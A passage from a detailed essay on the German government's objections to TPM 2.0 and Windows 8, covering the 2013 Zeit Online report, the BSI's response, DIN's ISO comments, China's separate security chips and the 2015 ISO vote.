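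The requirement happened to suit the German company Infineon, which makes discrete TPMs and, according to Redmondmag, had a seat on the TCG's board. The board seat may help explain why the government didn't ask for a domestic standard, since a German supplier already had a part in writing the international one.

### The reasoning behind sole control

The white paper gives few reasons for its demands, but the reasons are easy to infer. A public authority is responsible for keeping its data secret, unaltered and available. It can do this only if it decides what its computers run and when they stop. An outside firm that can alter or disable the security chip shares in that decision, and the firm may make mistakes or be subject to foreign law. So nobody outside the administration should have even partial control.

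Germany's argument allows for a TPM that its owner can switch on, manage and switch off. The government supported products based on the TCG's standards if they met its conditions, and thought the technology could greatly improve security. It wanted public offices to benefit from cheap mass-market hardware and urged German firms to join the TCG and sell products that followed its standards. It thought a country "going it alone" had little chance of success. In China, Jetway had tried something close to that and had no known customer by 2007.

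The demand for sole control is hard to reconcile with running Windows, which already lets Microsoft change the software on a ministry's computers with every update. In the forum post *Die Zeit about Windows8*, ^rooker objected that officials who took their own principle seriously would have to question closed, proprietary software altogether. The white paper's wording avoids this objection, because it demands control only over trusted computing systems, not over everything on the machine. But an official who worries about Microsoft's power over a security chip should presumably worry about its power over the operating system too.

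The German position makes more sense as a demand to be able to replace a supplier's software. An authority that stops trusting Microsoft can remove Windows and keep its computers, provided the chip and firmware let it install something else. Some German authorities were switching systems. Wolf Street's *LEAKED* (2013) noted that the city of Munich was finishing a ten-year move to Linux, a free operating system. Burksblog's *Windows 8 ist ein inakzeptables Sicherheitsrisiko* (2013) quoted a newspaper report that the foreign ministry had tried free software under an earlier minister and by 2011 was returning to Microsoft. If a supplier could decide which systems a machine would start, both authorities would need its permission to switch.

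In an office, the owner of a computer is the employer, and the white paper lets owners decide how much control to give the people who use their machines. When a ministry buys computers, owner control therefore means state control. Germany and China both wanted their governments to have final control over government computers. China pursued this by supervising the chip's maker, and Germany by limiting what anyone but the owner could do with the chip after it was sold. Private citizens gain much more from the German approach, because the same rule gives them final control over their computers at home.

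### Zeit Online's report of 20 August 2013

The white paper attracted far less attention than a news report nine months later. In June 2013 newspapers had begun to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. Redmondmag recalled that, according to those documents, Microsoft was the first company to join PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting data from internet firms. Microsoft denied giving the American government back-door access and said it handed over specific data only in response to legal demands. Reuters (2013) reported that the affair had become a political problem for Chancellor Angela Merkel before Germany's election on 22 September.

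On 20 August, at 16:34, Zeit Online, the website of the weekly *Die Zeit*, published an article by Patrick Beuth with a headline saying that the federal government was warning against Windows 8. Beuth had obtained internal government documents. Going by the copy that ^rooker kept of the first of its two pages, he named three changes that TPM 2.0 would bring:

- The chip would be active the first time anyone switched the computer on, so the buyer could no longer opt in.
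- The owner could no longer turn it off completely afterwards.
- The operating system would have supreme authority over the chip, which on a Windows machine meant Microsoft.

He expected nearly every Windows 8 computer on sale to follow the new standard by 2015, which helps explain why officials were worried about a chip that few of their machines contained yet.

The strongest official statement in the article came from a paper written in the economics ministry in early 2012. According to the paper, if full control over information technology were lost, nobody could guarantee confidentiality and integrity any longer, and the effects on the security of the federal administration's computers would be considerable. The paper concluded that trusted computing "in this form" was unacceptable for the administration and for operators of critical infrastructure.

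The ministry wrote this several months before the white paper and more than a year before Snowden's disclosures. Its "unacceptable" verdict can't have been a reaction to the disclosures, although most people first read it in that context. The ministry was also judging a draft, since the TCG did not publish TPM 2.0 until 2013. The words "in this form" suggest that the ministry would have accepted a different version, which the government then described in August 2012.

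Wolf Street, a blog that retold the article in English, reported that an authority it did not name had gone further in another internal document. The authority had considered Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 already unusable, but Windows 7 safe to run until 2020. Beuth also reported that German officials had tried to influence the TPM 2.0 specification and that the TCG had rebuffed them. Someone had remarked, "The NSA agrees," at one of the last meetings between the TCG and interested parties.

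That remark is weak evidence, though it became one of the most repeated details of the affair. Beuth did not name the speaker. The NSA is also responsible for protecting American government systems, so it had an ordinary reason to comment on a security standard. At most, the anecdote suggests that the TCG gave more weight to American officials than to German ones, which the Germans could reasonably resent.

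### The BSI's reply

The BSI published a statement on its website on 21 August. Trent (2013) reprinted it in full in *Germany Has Its Own Snowden?*, using a rough machine translation, and accused Beuth of letting his imagination run away with him.

The agency saw "some critical aspects" in certain uses of Windows 8 on hardware with a TPM 2.0, but said it was not warning the public, German companies or the federal administration against using Windows 8.

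The BSI then said that the combination could make some users considerably safer, namely those who could not or did not want to look after their own computers' security and who trusted the manufacturer to supply and maintain a safe system. It called this a legitimate use of the technology, provided manufacturers were open about its limits.

For the federal administration and critical infrastructure, however, the BSI said that Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 meant "a loss of control" over both the operating system and the hardware. An unintended error by the hardware maker, the operating system's maker or even the owner could stop a machine from working and, in a serious case, make the hardware permanently useless. The BSI said this would be unacceptable to the administration and to other users. It also warned that third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage. Reuters pointed out that the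 agency did not say exactly how the loss of control could happen.

The BSI wrote mainly about the risk that computers might stop working (availability), whereas the passages Beuth quoted from the ministry paper concern the risk that outsiders might read or alter data (confidentiality and integrity). Even a power company that trusts Microsoft completely has good reason to worry about availability, because a mistake in an update could shut down its control room. The white paper had already required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to restore their systems quickly in a crisis, and had ruled out external control over availability.

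Readers disagreed about whether the BSI had retreated. In a thread on the FSFE's German mailing list (Chris, Kehl and colleagues, 2013), Bernhard Reiter argued that pointing out risks is a kind of warning, though a much narrower one than the press had reported. He disclosed that his company sometimes worked for the BSI. Michael Kesper replied that the agency had cancelled out its warning in the next paragraph, which he read as saying that anyone who trusted Microsoft and the PC makers had nothing to fear. Kirschner suspected that the BSI had come under heavy pressure because of the article.

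Reiter's reading fits the text best. The BSI rejected the word "warn", but it called complete control, with a conscious opt-in and a later opt-out, a fundamental condition for using hardware and operating systems responsibly. It also said users should be free to choose other operating systems and applications, and it referred readers to the white paper. If Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 brought a loss of control, it failed the white paper's test for federal use, though the BSI did not say so explicitly. The agency said the risks needed attention and that it would keep talking to the TCG and the manufacturers. Microsoft replied that PC makers could sell machines with the chip turned off.

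### Who said what

Much of the later confusion came from running together what four different parties had said.

| Claim | Origin |
|---|---|
| Trusted computing "in this form" is unacceptable for the federal administration and critical infrastructure | Economics ministry paper, early 2012 |
| Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 is already unusable, but Windows 7 is safe until 2020 | Another internal document, author unnamed |
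| The combination brings a loss of control, and could leave hardware useless or open to sabotage | BSI, August 2013 |
| The combination can make users who trust the manufacturer safer | BSI, August 2013 |
| Windows 8 contains a back door that nobody can close, which could let in Microsoft and therefore the NSA | Patrick Beuth, who attributed the back door to federal experts but did not quote them saying so |
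| Makers can copy the chip's secret keys during production, which makes it "a dream chip" for the NSA | Rüdiger Weis, cryptographer |

Weis, a professor in Berlin who had worked on trusted computing for years, told Beuth in an interview that the TPM was a special surveillance chip and that users would largely lose control over their own hardware and software. He said that chip makers generate a secret key outside the chip and then transfer it, which would let them copy every key. He thought American law might require such copies and forbid anyone to report them. The other realistic scenario, he said, was that the chip makers were out of the NSA's reach but in China.

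The TCG lets a maker inject the seed for the endorsement key from outside the chip, so the copying that Weis described was possible, but he offered no evidence that it had happened. His worry was about the chip's origin as well as its owner's control, which makes it closer to China's case than to the white paper's. Giving the owner every switch and password the government asked for would not prevent such copying.

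The press often attributed these fears to the government. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Warns on the Security Dangers of Windows 8* reported that the government feared American law could secretly compel Microsoft to hand over TPM keys to the NSA. The passages quoted from the ministry paper mention neither keys nor the NSA. The claim most closely matches what Weis said about chip makers.

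Other outlets attributed the leaked papers to the wrong authority. Wolf Street called them internal BSI documents. Myers's *Windows 8 is a Security Risk, German Government Says* did too, and added that a BSI memo had found secret access for companies like Microsoft. The Australian site iTnews put "Backdoor for NSA" directly under the headline *German infosec agency warns against Trusted Computing in Windows 8*. In Germany, 3DCenter (2013) also attributed the warning of a high danger to the BSI. Beuth was partly responsible, because he had listed the BSI's experts among those who warned "unmistakably" against using the new generation of trusted computing in German public offices. But he had attributed the "unacceptable" verdict to the economics ministry.

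Wolf Street's *German Gov. CONFIRMS* announced that the BSI had confirmed the blog's story and had warned federal bodies not to use Windows 8 with TPM 2.0, even though the BSI had opened its statement by denying that it had given such a warning. The blog reasoned that the BSI's conditions were not met, so the BSI must be warning against use. The first claim is a fair reading of the statement, but the second attributes to the BSI a warning it did not give.

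Some journalists were more careful. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Seeks Calm On German Security Panic Over Windows 8* attributed the back-door claim to the Zeit reporter. Tom's Guide's *Is the National Security Agency using Microsoft's Trusted Computing initiative to spy* pointed out that neither the newspaper nor the memo offered any proof that the NSA was spying on Windows users.

### Why the article disappeared

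Zeit Online took the article offline because of a court order, not because it had retracted the story. In a notice timed at 10:47 on 28 August 2013, which Kirschner copied into the mailing-list thread, it told readers that Microsoft had obtained a preliminary injunction. Zeit Online was contesting the order and could not distribute the article until the court decided.

According to WBS.LEGAL, a German law firm whose account takes Microsoft's side, Microsoft first asked for the article's removal and went to court when that failed. Zeit Online had to change the headline, but it said it would fight for the right to publish the original. ^rooker recorded the changes. The original headline reported that the government was warning against using Windows 8, while the new one reported that federal agencies "see risks" in using it. The original summary called Windows 8 an unacceptable security risk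 and trusted computing a back door for the NSA. The new summary reported only that government experts saw a security problem for public authorities.

Neither WBS.LEGAL nor Zeit Online's notice gives the court's reasons. The changes suggest that Microsoft's complaint was about the headline and summary, the parts that went furthest beyond the documents. The changes give no reason to doubt the ministry paper, which the BSI mentioned in its own statement without disputing that it was genuine.

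### DIN's comments on the ISO draft

Germany made its most detailed objections a year later and with much less publicity. The TCG had submitted TPM 2.0 to ISO and IEC to replace their 2009 standard, which corresponds to TPM 1.2. The draft dates from July 2014, according to the catalogue entry *Information technology* (2014) from DIN, the German standards institute, which represents the country at ISO. The German ISO/IEC member body (2014) dated its comments on part 1, the architecture volume, 8 October 2014. Its comments on part 4 (German ISO/IEC member body, 2014) have the same date and repeat the general objections, but leave out those that quote particular clauses. Most of the comments end by asking the TCG to withdraw the proposal.

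Many of the objections concern procedure. TPM 2.0 reached ISO by a fast track on which an approved outside organisation submits a finished specification for a vote. The Germans complained that:

- ISO's rules call for a review of each standard within five years, and nobody had held the review ballot for the 2009 standard. "For formal reasons alone", they argued, the draft could not count as a revision.
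- The new text was so different from the old one, and so much more complex, that the fast track left no room to deal with national bodies' concerns.
- The TCG had not worked openly with the ISO and IEC subcommittee for IT security and had not taken proper account of critical comments. German experts had sent technical comments in 2012 and wanted to discuss them again, to find out what had become of them.
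- The TCG had neglected the 2009 standard, especially its cryptographic algorithms, although it had a duty to maintain it.

They concluded that the TCG's right to use the fast track was in doubt. DIN's records lend some support to the complaint about bypassing security experts. DIN listed a general steering committee as the German group responsible for the 2014 draft, but DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2026) lists its information security committee for a revision of the standard that began on 29 May 2026.

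These points would have applied to any specification, but Germany's objections to the content of this one begin with the white paper. The German ISO/IEC member body wrote that, unlike the 2009 standard, TPM 2.0 did not ensure conformity with the government's August 2012 requirements, especially those on control. It feared that chips meeting these requirements might soon stop counting as state of the art, leaving buyers who wanted them with an outdated standard.

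The Germans then judged the redesign by the white paper's conditions. They objected that the chip arrived switched on, that the manufacturer decided whether anyone could disable it, and that firmware or the operating system could override the owner. The draft also left the owner's passwords to the operating system without settling who controlled them. "We do not agree with this", the Germans wrote. They also rejected the TCG's main reason for the redesign, that it would help company IT departments manage computers remotely. Those departments own their computers, so owner control would not have prevented them from doing so.

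A more general criticism was that the draft guaranteed too little. It let makers omit any command not expressly marked as mandatory, so a chip could conform to the standard but lack commands that an owner needed for control. Direct anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is, had become optional. A particular TPM 2.0 might still meet every German demand, but a buyer could no longer tell this from the name "TPM 2.0".

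The legal argument was weaker. In their comments, the Germans doubted whether the draft was compatible with the right to confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, which Germany's constitutional court had recognised in 2008 in a case about state agencies secretly searching people's computers. It was far from clear that this right also covered a chip standard, let alone the government's own machines, which the Germans feared could end up "under alien control".

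Germany's comments on cryptography are inconsistent. Germany objected that the draft still allowed SHA-1, which it said had been broken for many years, and that the draft set no minimum length for RSA keys. But SHA-1 was the only hash function in the 2009 standard that Germany wanted to keep, so withdrawing TPM 2.0 would not have improved the cryptography until somebody updated the older standard. Germany asked for such an update, but elsewhere it proposed "stabilizing" the 2009 standard, which would have frozen it. It also noted in another comment that the rules do not allow fast-track standards to be stabilized. The repetitions and contradictions suggest that several people contributed comments and nobody reconciled them.

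The claim that the 2009 standard met the German requirements also needs qualification. According to the comments themselves, part of what made TPM 1.2 acceptable was in other TCG documents. The comments also include a request for ISO to publish a protection profile that follows the German government's requirements. A protection profile is a standard list of security claims, in this case for EAL4+ certification. With such a profile, a laboratory could have checked for owner control as well as resistance to attack.

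Germany's most constructive proposal would have let TPM 2.0 go ahead, with the TCG writing separate profiles for different kinds of device. At least one profile for general-purpose computers would have given owners guarantees as strong as those of TPM 1.2. The Germans conceded that the design was "a perfect fit" for appliances, which somebody other than the user controls anyway, but they did not want ordinary PCs and servers to become appliances. ISO and IEC published TPM 2.0 as a standard in 2015 over these objections.

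## The industry's case for one international standard

The companies behind the TPM wanted every country to use the same specification. They argued for this mostly in press releases and company blogs, where they wrote more about the benefits than the objections, but their reasoning is clear enough to test.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Adds Security to Platforms Using Windows 8 and Windows Server 2012* (2012) said the consortium's standards were open and worked "across platforms and geographies". It added that organisations reduce their total costs by using security hardware already built into their machines. Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) called the standard vendor-neutral and said that an open public review had made the specification completely transparent.

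### Compatibility, cost and scrutiny

Compatibility is the most practical of these benefits. A company with laptops from four makers can check all of them with the same server software if every chip accepts the same commands and reports in the same format. If one maker switches to a TCM, the company needs a second set of software. Developers also have to write a second version of any program that uses the chip, and computer makers have to design separate models.

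The industry's cost argument is about testing, because an evaluation costs roughly the same whether the maker sells a thousand chips or a hundred million. Scott (2015), in *Trusted platform module is first to meet TPM 2.0 standard*, reported that the BSI had certified an Infineon TPM 2.0 to EAL4+, the level Germany's white paper required. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Certifies Infineon TPM* noted that Google's OnHub router and Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 tablet both used chips from the same product line. Companies with very different products could therefore rely on one supplier's testing.

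The saving depends heavily on the size of the market. If one evaluation cost a million euros, to take an illustrative figure, it would add one cent per machine in a market of 100 million machines, 20 cents per machine for the five million secure PCs that China was expected to buy in 2008, and 20 euros per machine in a small country that bought 50,000. The real figures would differ, since each chip model needs its own evaluation. The cost of testing was never likely to stop China from having its own chip, but it is a much better argument against a separate chip for a smaller country.

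A national chip may also get less unpaid testing. Researchers tend to study widely used products, so fewer of them will look for flaws in a chip sold in one country, especially if they can't easily buy it or read its specification. Anyone can read the TPM specification, which allowed the German comments on the 2014 draft to quote the clauses they objected to.

But a buyer can't verify a chip by reading its specification. The abstract of ISO/IEC (2015) states that security levels are outside the standard's scope and that this limits the assurance the standard provides by itself. A buyer who wants to know how well a particular TPM resists attack still needs a laboratory's certificate for that product.

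A shared design can also spread mistakes. DIN (2014) quoted the draft's warning that the reference implementation, the sample code published with the specification, probably contained errors, some of which could make a TPM fail or let an attacker exploit it. Chip makers who reuse that code may copy its errors. Researchers would probably find such a flaw sooner in a common chip than in an obscure one, but it would affect many countries at once. This is a reason to want several independent implementations, but firms in different countries can write those from the same specification, so it is only a weak reason to want several specifications.

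### Microsoft's answer to the BSI and the 2015 requirement

Microsoft told the BSI in August 2013 that PC makers could sell machines with the chip turned off. On this view, Germany was objecting to a setting, and buyers who disliked it could order a machine configured differently.

The German hardware site 3DCenter (2013), relaying a ZDNet report, wrote that Microsoft planned to require a TPM 2.0 in every system certified for Windows 8.1, starting in 2015. Certification let PC makers put the Windows logo on their products. 3DCenter said that PC makers prized the logo and that hardly any devices came without it. The requirement did not apply to computers that people assembled themselves.

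The TCG called the TPM "optional" in its December 2012 release about Windows 8. That was accurate for Windows 8, but by the following summer Microsoft was planning to require the TPM on certified machines.

The reply and the requirement do not strictly contradict each other, because a computer can contain a TPM that is switched off. 3DCenter at first assumed that a certified machine would also have to ship with the chip on. It then added, citing the German news service Heise, that under the TPM 2.0 specification the chip is on by default, but turning it off is not ruled out and is left to the device maker. Whether a maker could ship a certified PC with the chip off therefore depended on Microsoft's certification rules. If those rules required an active chip, a buyer who wanted it off would have had to find a maker willing to sell a PC without the logo.

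Large buyers could probably have managed this. 3DCenter suggested that the German government could specify "without TPM 2.0" in a call for tenders. A private customer in a shop couldn't set such terms and would have depended on the maker to include a switch in the firmware menu. 3DCenter expected most mainboard makers to do so.

Microsoft's reply therefore addressed a ministry's problem better than a citizen's, but it was incomplete even for a ministry. The white paper also demanded owner control over chips in use. A ministry could order the chip turned off, but if it wanted the chip's protection, it had to accept a TPM whose firmware had more authority over it than the owner did.

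The industry preferred a chip that is on from the start, and Microsoft wrote in 2015 that it wanted devices to be "secure by default". Most people never open a firmware menu, so a chip that ships switched off protects few of them, and software developers have little reason to write programs for it. The BSI had accepted part of this argument in its statement. The TCG also said that Windows Server 2012 would make the TPM more useful to IT managers by setting it up and managing it automatically, but German officials objected to much the same arrangement.

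Defaults matter much less to a government department, which has staff to configure its machines. Microsoft seems to have partly recognised this. It said in its 2015 post that the hardware requirements for Windows 10 allowed "tailored TPM 2.0 deployments for organizations" that needed more flexibility. It did not explain what an organisation could change, so it is unclear how far this met the German demand for sole control.

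### The trade complaint against China

Foreign companies complained that they could not get a licence to sell security chips in China, however good the chips were. The German white paper, by contrast, listed requirements that a chip maker from any country could try to meet.

European industry was still asking for better access long after the TPM dispute. *Normungspolitik in China* (2022), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, recommended that the German government and the European Commission press for open, fair and accessible conditions for European firms in all Chinese standards work, whichever organisation ran it, and always insist on reciprocity. Bitkom was writing about standards in general, but the complaint fits the TCM well, because foreign chip makers would have had to follow a specification they had no part in writing.

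A dispute over Wi-Fi encryption shows how China answered such complaints. China had developed its own standard, WAPI, and planned to make it compulsory. According to TV Technology's *Chinese encryption technology rejected*, it dropped the plan after the American government complained that the rule would hamper foreign companies' access to the Chinese market. China then sought international approval for WAPI at ISO, in competition with the American-backed 802.11i, but only eight of 25 members voted for WAPI.

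Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006) reported that those who voted against WAPI were concerned that outsiders had been unable to take part in its development and that China had released too little information about it. According to the same article, the Chinese government had promoted WAPI as the more secure standard, and a Chinese standards official said that diplomatic relations between the United States and other nations had influenced the vote. TV Technology reported that the Chinese group behind WAPI accused supporters of the American standard, without giving details, of "dirty tricks including deception, misinformation".

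The Chinese replies to the charge of protectionism cited security and lobbying by large states. Outsiders found the security claim hard to accept because China had released so little information about WAPI. The lobbying claim is more plausible, since large states do lobby in ISO votes, but the official offered no evidence that lobbying decided this one. Even without lobbying, ISO members had good reason to reject a security standard they could not properly examine.

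Critics could turn the same reasoning against the TCG, whose openness the German comments of 2014 had questioned. One important difference was that the TPM specification was public, while WAPI's opponents said they had seen too little of WAPI. But outsiders can still have little influence over a specification that is public. Microsoft used "complete transparency" to describe what people could read and comment on, whereas the Germans were complaining about what had happened to their comments.

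China's argument for domestic security chips is harder to dismiss than its argument for WAPI. Because no test can prove a chip trustworthy, a rule that lists only technical properties will not exclude a dishonest maker. A state might therefore use a firm's nationality as a rough guide to which makers it can supervise. Foreign companies could reply that a less restrictive rule would work about as well, such as admitting foreign-owned firms that make the chips in China under inspection. Given that alternative, OSCCA's practice of certifying only Chinese-owned firms is difficult to justify, unless the regulator believed that a foreign parent company could secretly overrule its Chinese managers.

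The industry also tried to persuade Chinese firms to join the common effort. In December 2009 the Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced a Greater China Regional Forum at an event in Beijing, to promote its standards and invite local organisations to take part. Lenovo already sat on the group's board. Some time after 2015 the group announced that Huawei had joined too. Chinese companies then held two of the twelve seats, American companies held eight, and Fujitsu and Infineon held the other two. Chinese firms could influence the specification from inside but could not outvote the Americans.

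### Chinese algorithms in TPM 2.0

TPM 2.0 removed one cause of the dispute by letting chip makers use Chinese cryptography. ISO/IEC (2009), the international edition of TPM 1.2, lists an "SHA-1 Engine" among the chip's components, so a chip that used the Chinese hash function SM3 instead would not have conformed.

TPM 2.0 gives every algorithm an identification number. In the TCG's list, the hash function SHA-256 is number 11 and SM3 is number 18. A program's command to create a key or compute a digest includes the number of the algorithm to use. The chip carries out the command if it supports that algorithm and returns an error otherwise. The TCG can add an algorithm by assigning it a number, without changing the commands. Microsoft justified this design on engineering grounds, saying it makes algorithms easier to change when someone finds a major weakness in one.

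The second part of ISO/IEC (2015), which defines these numbers, cites the Chinese specifications GM/T 0002, 0003 and 0004. According to the reference list published by Code of China, these specify SM4, SM2 and SM3 respectively. WAPI also used SM4, under the name SMS4. ISO members rejected WAPI as a separate standard in 2006, but in 2015 they approved a standard that included its cipher as one option among many.

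A Chinese ministry can therefore use a TPM 2.0 without relying on foreign cryptography. The chip can use SM3 for its registers and sign its reports with an SM2 key. It may also keep a second set of registers that use SHA-256. If the chip has both a Chinese and a foreign type of signing key, with a certificate for each, the same machine can send reports to both Chinese and foreign servers.

This answers the worry that a foreign agency knew of a secret weakness in RSA or SHA-1. It doesn't stop the chip maker from using a stored copy of the seed to compute the endorsement key, which is as easy for an SM2 key as for an RSA one. A Chinese ministry would therefore have nearly as much reason to distrust an American company's TPM that used only Chinese algorithms as one that used RSA and SHA-1.

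The choice of algorithms also does not settle who certifies the endorsement key. A Chinese authority can issue certificates for Chinese chips, and any server that trusts that authority will then accept the chips' reports, but an American bank may decide not to trust it. The standard meant that China could run its own system with the international commands, but it could not make anyone outside China believe the reports.

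The freedom to choose algorithms also weakens the industry's argument about compatibility. One chip might support only RSA and SHA-256, another only SM2 and SM3, and both could follow the TPM 2.0 specification. A server that supported only one pair of algorithms could not check the other chip's reports. Other TCG documents can narrow the choice for a particular kind of device, such as a PC, but a state that insists on its own algorithms may not adopt them. China and the rest of the world would still share the command language, which saves software developers a good deal of work but does not ensure that machines everywhere can check each other's reports.

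The flexibility also did not end China's separate standards. In July 2025, a Chinese standards committee announced a revision of the country's own trusted computing specification for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard* (2025).

### The ballots of 2009 and 2015

ISO approval mattered to the companies for commercial reasons. When ISO and IEC published TPM 1.2 as a standard in 2009, Scott Rotondo, president of the Trusted Computing Group, said it would protect investments in development and help the market grow (Trusted Computing Group 2009). Approval also helped in trade disputes, because World Trade Organization members must base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, unless the standards would not achieve a legitimate aim such as national security.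 China's ban on foreign TPMs began before an international TPM standard existed.

Preparations for the 2009 standard involved the security experts whom Germany later accused the TCG of neglecting. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27*, a Microsoft trip report apparently from late 2008, records a one-day meeting to agree to fast-track the TCG's standards, held after the regular meetings of the IT security subcommittee's working groups. Publication requires approval by at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote, according to the foreword to ISO/IEC (2009).

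TPM 1.2 passed that test, but the TCG's announcement did not list the votes, and how China voted in 2009 remains unclear. China had issued a rival specification in December 2007, which suggests opposition, but OSCCA had also licensed domestic chips that followed TPM 1.2, which suggests support. Germany probably had no strong objection. In its 2014 comments, Germany said that TPM 1.2 and its accompanying documents were in line with government papers on trusted computing from 2004 and 2007.

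The second ballot is better documented. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) names 23 countries that voted in favour:

- In Europe: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom.
- In Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, Japan, Malaysia and South Korea.
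- In the Middle East and Africa: Ghana, Lebanon, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.
- In North America: Canada and the United States.

Germany is not on the list. It may have voted against the standard, abstained or not voted. A vote against seems most likely, because its comments of October 2014 repeatedly asked the TCG to withdraw the draft. But the TCG announced the result almost nine months later, and Germany could have softened its position by the final ballot.

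Under the 75 per cent rule, if the list of 23 is complete, at most 30 countries voted for or against, so no more than seven opposed the standard. Germany failed to persuade several of its closest partners, including France and the Netherlands, while China and Russia voted with the United States.

Microsoft presented the result as a sign of growing concern about cybersecurity and of the TCG's "inclusive and collaborative" way of working. Many countries backed the standard, but a vote for an ISO standard does not oblige a government to buy the product, admit foreign makers or give up a national alternative, so China could approve TPM 2.0 and keep its licensing rules.

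The outcome did include something close to one of Germany's requests. Germany had worried that the new edition would replace the old one, as new editions normally do, but ISO's catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2009) states that the older edition "exceptionally remains valid until 2025". According to a similar entry for another part of ISO/IEC (2009), the extension was meant to allow time for technical work on tailoring the 2015 edition to users' "security and privacy objectives". That entry does not say who asked for the extension, but the wording is close to Germany's proposal for separate profiles.

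Both countries are due to get another chance to vote on the standard. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2026) lists a twelve-week ballot on the next edition starting on 22 September 2026, which would close in mid-December. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 11889-1* (2026) lists that edition as the planned replacement for the 2015 standard.

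## Could a TPM have given Microsoft or an intelligence agency control of a computer?

Some of the fears in 2013 went well beyond anything the German government had written. iTnews reported a fear that the NSA had back doors into trusted computing and could use them to take over, monitor or sabotage computers. A chip that gave someone one of these abilities would not necessarily give them the others, so the table splits the fear into six claims.

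| Claim | What TCG's rules allow | What else would have to cooperate | Could the owner detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can operate the machine through the chip | Nothing of the kind, since the chip only answers commands | Firmware, the operating system or another processor with network access | Sometimes, from network traffic |
| A vendor can block software | The chip may record software but does not stop it | Secure Boot, the operating system or a remote checker | Yes, because the software does not run |
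| The maker keeps copies of the chip's keys | The maker may inject the endorsement seed, which makes a copy possible | Nothing to make the copy, but a way into the machine to profit from it | No |
| The chip's random numbers are weak | Makers have much freedom in designing the generator | Nothing | Rarely, and hardly ever from one chip |
| The chip has hidden functions | Makers may add commands of their own | Something that sends the chip the hidden command | Partly, by watching the connection to a discrete chip |
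| The chip's failure or revocation can stop the machine | Firmware may disable the chip's functions or replace its seeds | Software that depends on keys in the chip | Yes, but usually too late |

### Operating a computer or blocking its software

*SiSyPHuS Win10*, the BSI's study of the security functions of Windows 10, confirms that a TPM only responds to commands. A TPM therefore cannot operate a computer by itself. To control the machine, an outsider would also need software or firmware on it that carries out instructions from outside. That software or firmware would already give them control, so they would hardly need the TPM. Microsoft has this kind of control over every Windows computer that installs its updates.

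*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) reports that Intel's firmware TPM runs on the Management Engine, a small separate processor inside all Intel chipsets. The Management Engine also supports a technology that lets companies manage their PCs remotely, and other researchers had already found flaws that could let an attacker take over the Management Engine. It therefore comes much closer than the TPM to what people feared in 2013. Turning off the TPM would not remove this risk, because the Management Engine would keep running.

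Windows 10 itself lets trusted programs run and blocks untrusted ones, a job that Tom's Guide attributed to TPMs in 2013. The BSI found that each part of Windows checks the digital signature of the next part before starting it, using a Microsoft certificate written into the boot manager, the loader and the kernel. During startup, the TPM records measurements and helps unlock encrypted disks.

Microsoft would have a more serious form of control if it could stop a computer from running a different operating system. Secure Boot makes this possible, and it has happened by accident. Ars Technica reported in August 2024 that a Windows security update had stopped Linux from starting on some computers with both systems installed, because the update marked older Linux boot loaders as unsafe. Microsoft had said the change would not apply to such machines. The BSI had warned of this kind of unintended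 error in 2013, but the TPM played no part in the 2024 failure.

### Who owns the chip under Windows 10

The BSI was later able to check how Windows treats an owner who wants to manage the TPM without Microsoft's help. The main part of its study on TPMs, *Work Package 5* (2019), is dated March of that year. The German security company ERNW carried out a separate test of TPM ownership in August and September 2019, according to the BSI's *Trusted Platform Module Provisioning (Version 1.0)* (2020).

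ERNW set the TPM's owner password in Linux, then looked at how Windows 10 handled the chip. Windows could not use that password and did not set up the TPM again. Its menus had no place to enter the password, so a user could not run commands that needed it, such as the command to change the password. The BSI explained that Windows does not treat a TPM as trustworthy if someone took ownership of it in another operating system.

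The main study looked at a 2016 version of Windows 10. The BSI then compared that version with a later one, which Microsoft supports until 2029, and found no significant change in how Windows handles the TPM.

These results support part of the 2013 concern. Windows gives the owner full use of the TPM only if Windows itself took ownership. A ministry that set and kept the owner password itself, as the demand for sole control implies, would lose some of the chip's functions under Windows. This puts pressure on owners to let Microsoft's software manage the chip, and the white paper said nobody should be able to force a public authority into such an arrangement.

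But the results also count against the strongest version of the concern, that the operating system would have supreme authority over the chip. Windows left ERNW's password in place and did not take over managing the chip. The test also provides no evidence that Microsoft could reach a TPM from outside.

Microsoft's 2013 reply to the critics seems about half right. According to ITPro's *Windows 8 could be NSA Trojan, German government warns*, the company said that users could clear the TPM so that another operating system could own it. That fits what ERNW found, and an owner who switches from Windows to Linux can keep using the chip. Clearing it helps less if the owner uses both systems or wants to hold the password while running Windows. Microsoft also said that manufacturers could turn the chip off, but it mentioned only x86 machines, the usual design for PCs, which left out Windows RT tablets.

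### Copied keys

A maker's copy of a TPM's endorsement seed could help an intelligence agency hide a break-in, though it would not let the agency into the computer or decrypt its disk. Suppose the agency has already broken into a ministry's laptop and changed the operating system. The ministry's server would normally detect the change at the next attestation. With the endorsement key, which is derived from the seed, the agency could obtain a certificate for its own attestation key and use that key to report that the operating system was unchanged.

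A cautious ministry could replace the endorsement seed if the firmware allowed it. *Package tss*, the documentation of a software library for TPMs, describes a command that replaces the seed with a value from the chip's random number generator. The ministry would then have to certify the new key itself. Its own servers could accept that certificate, but other organisations might not. The ministry would still rely on the chip maker, which designed the random number generator.

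### Random numbers and Dual_EC_DRBG

A secretly weakened random number generator would do more damage than a copied endorsement key, because the chip's storage keys also depend on the generator. Anyone who could predict its output could work out those keys and decrypt whatever they protected. They would need a copy of the encrypted data, but no help from Microsoft or the computer maker.

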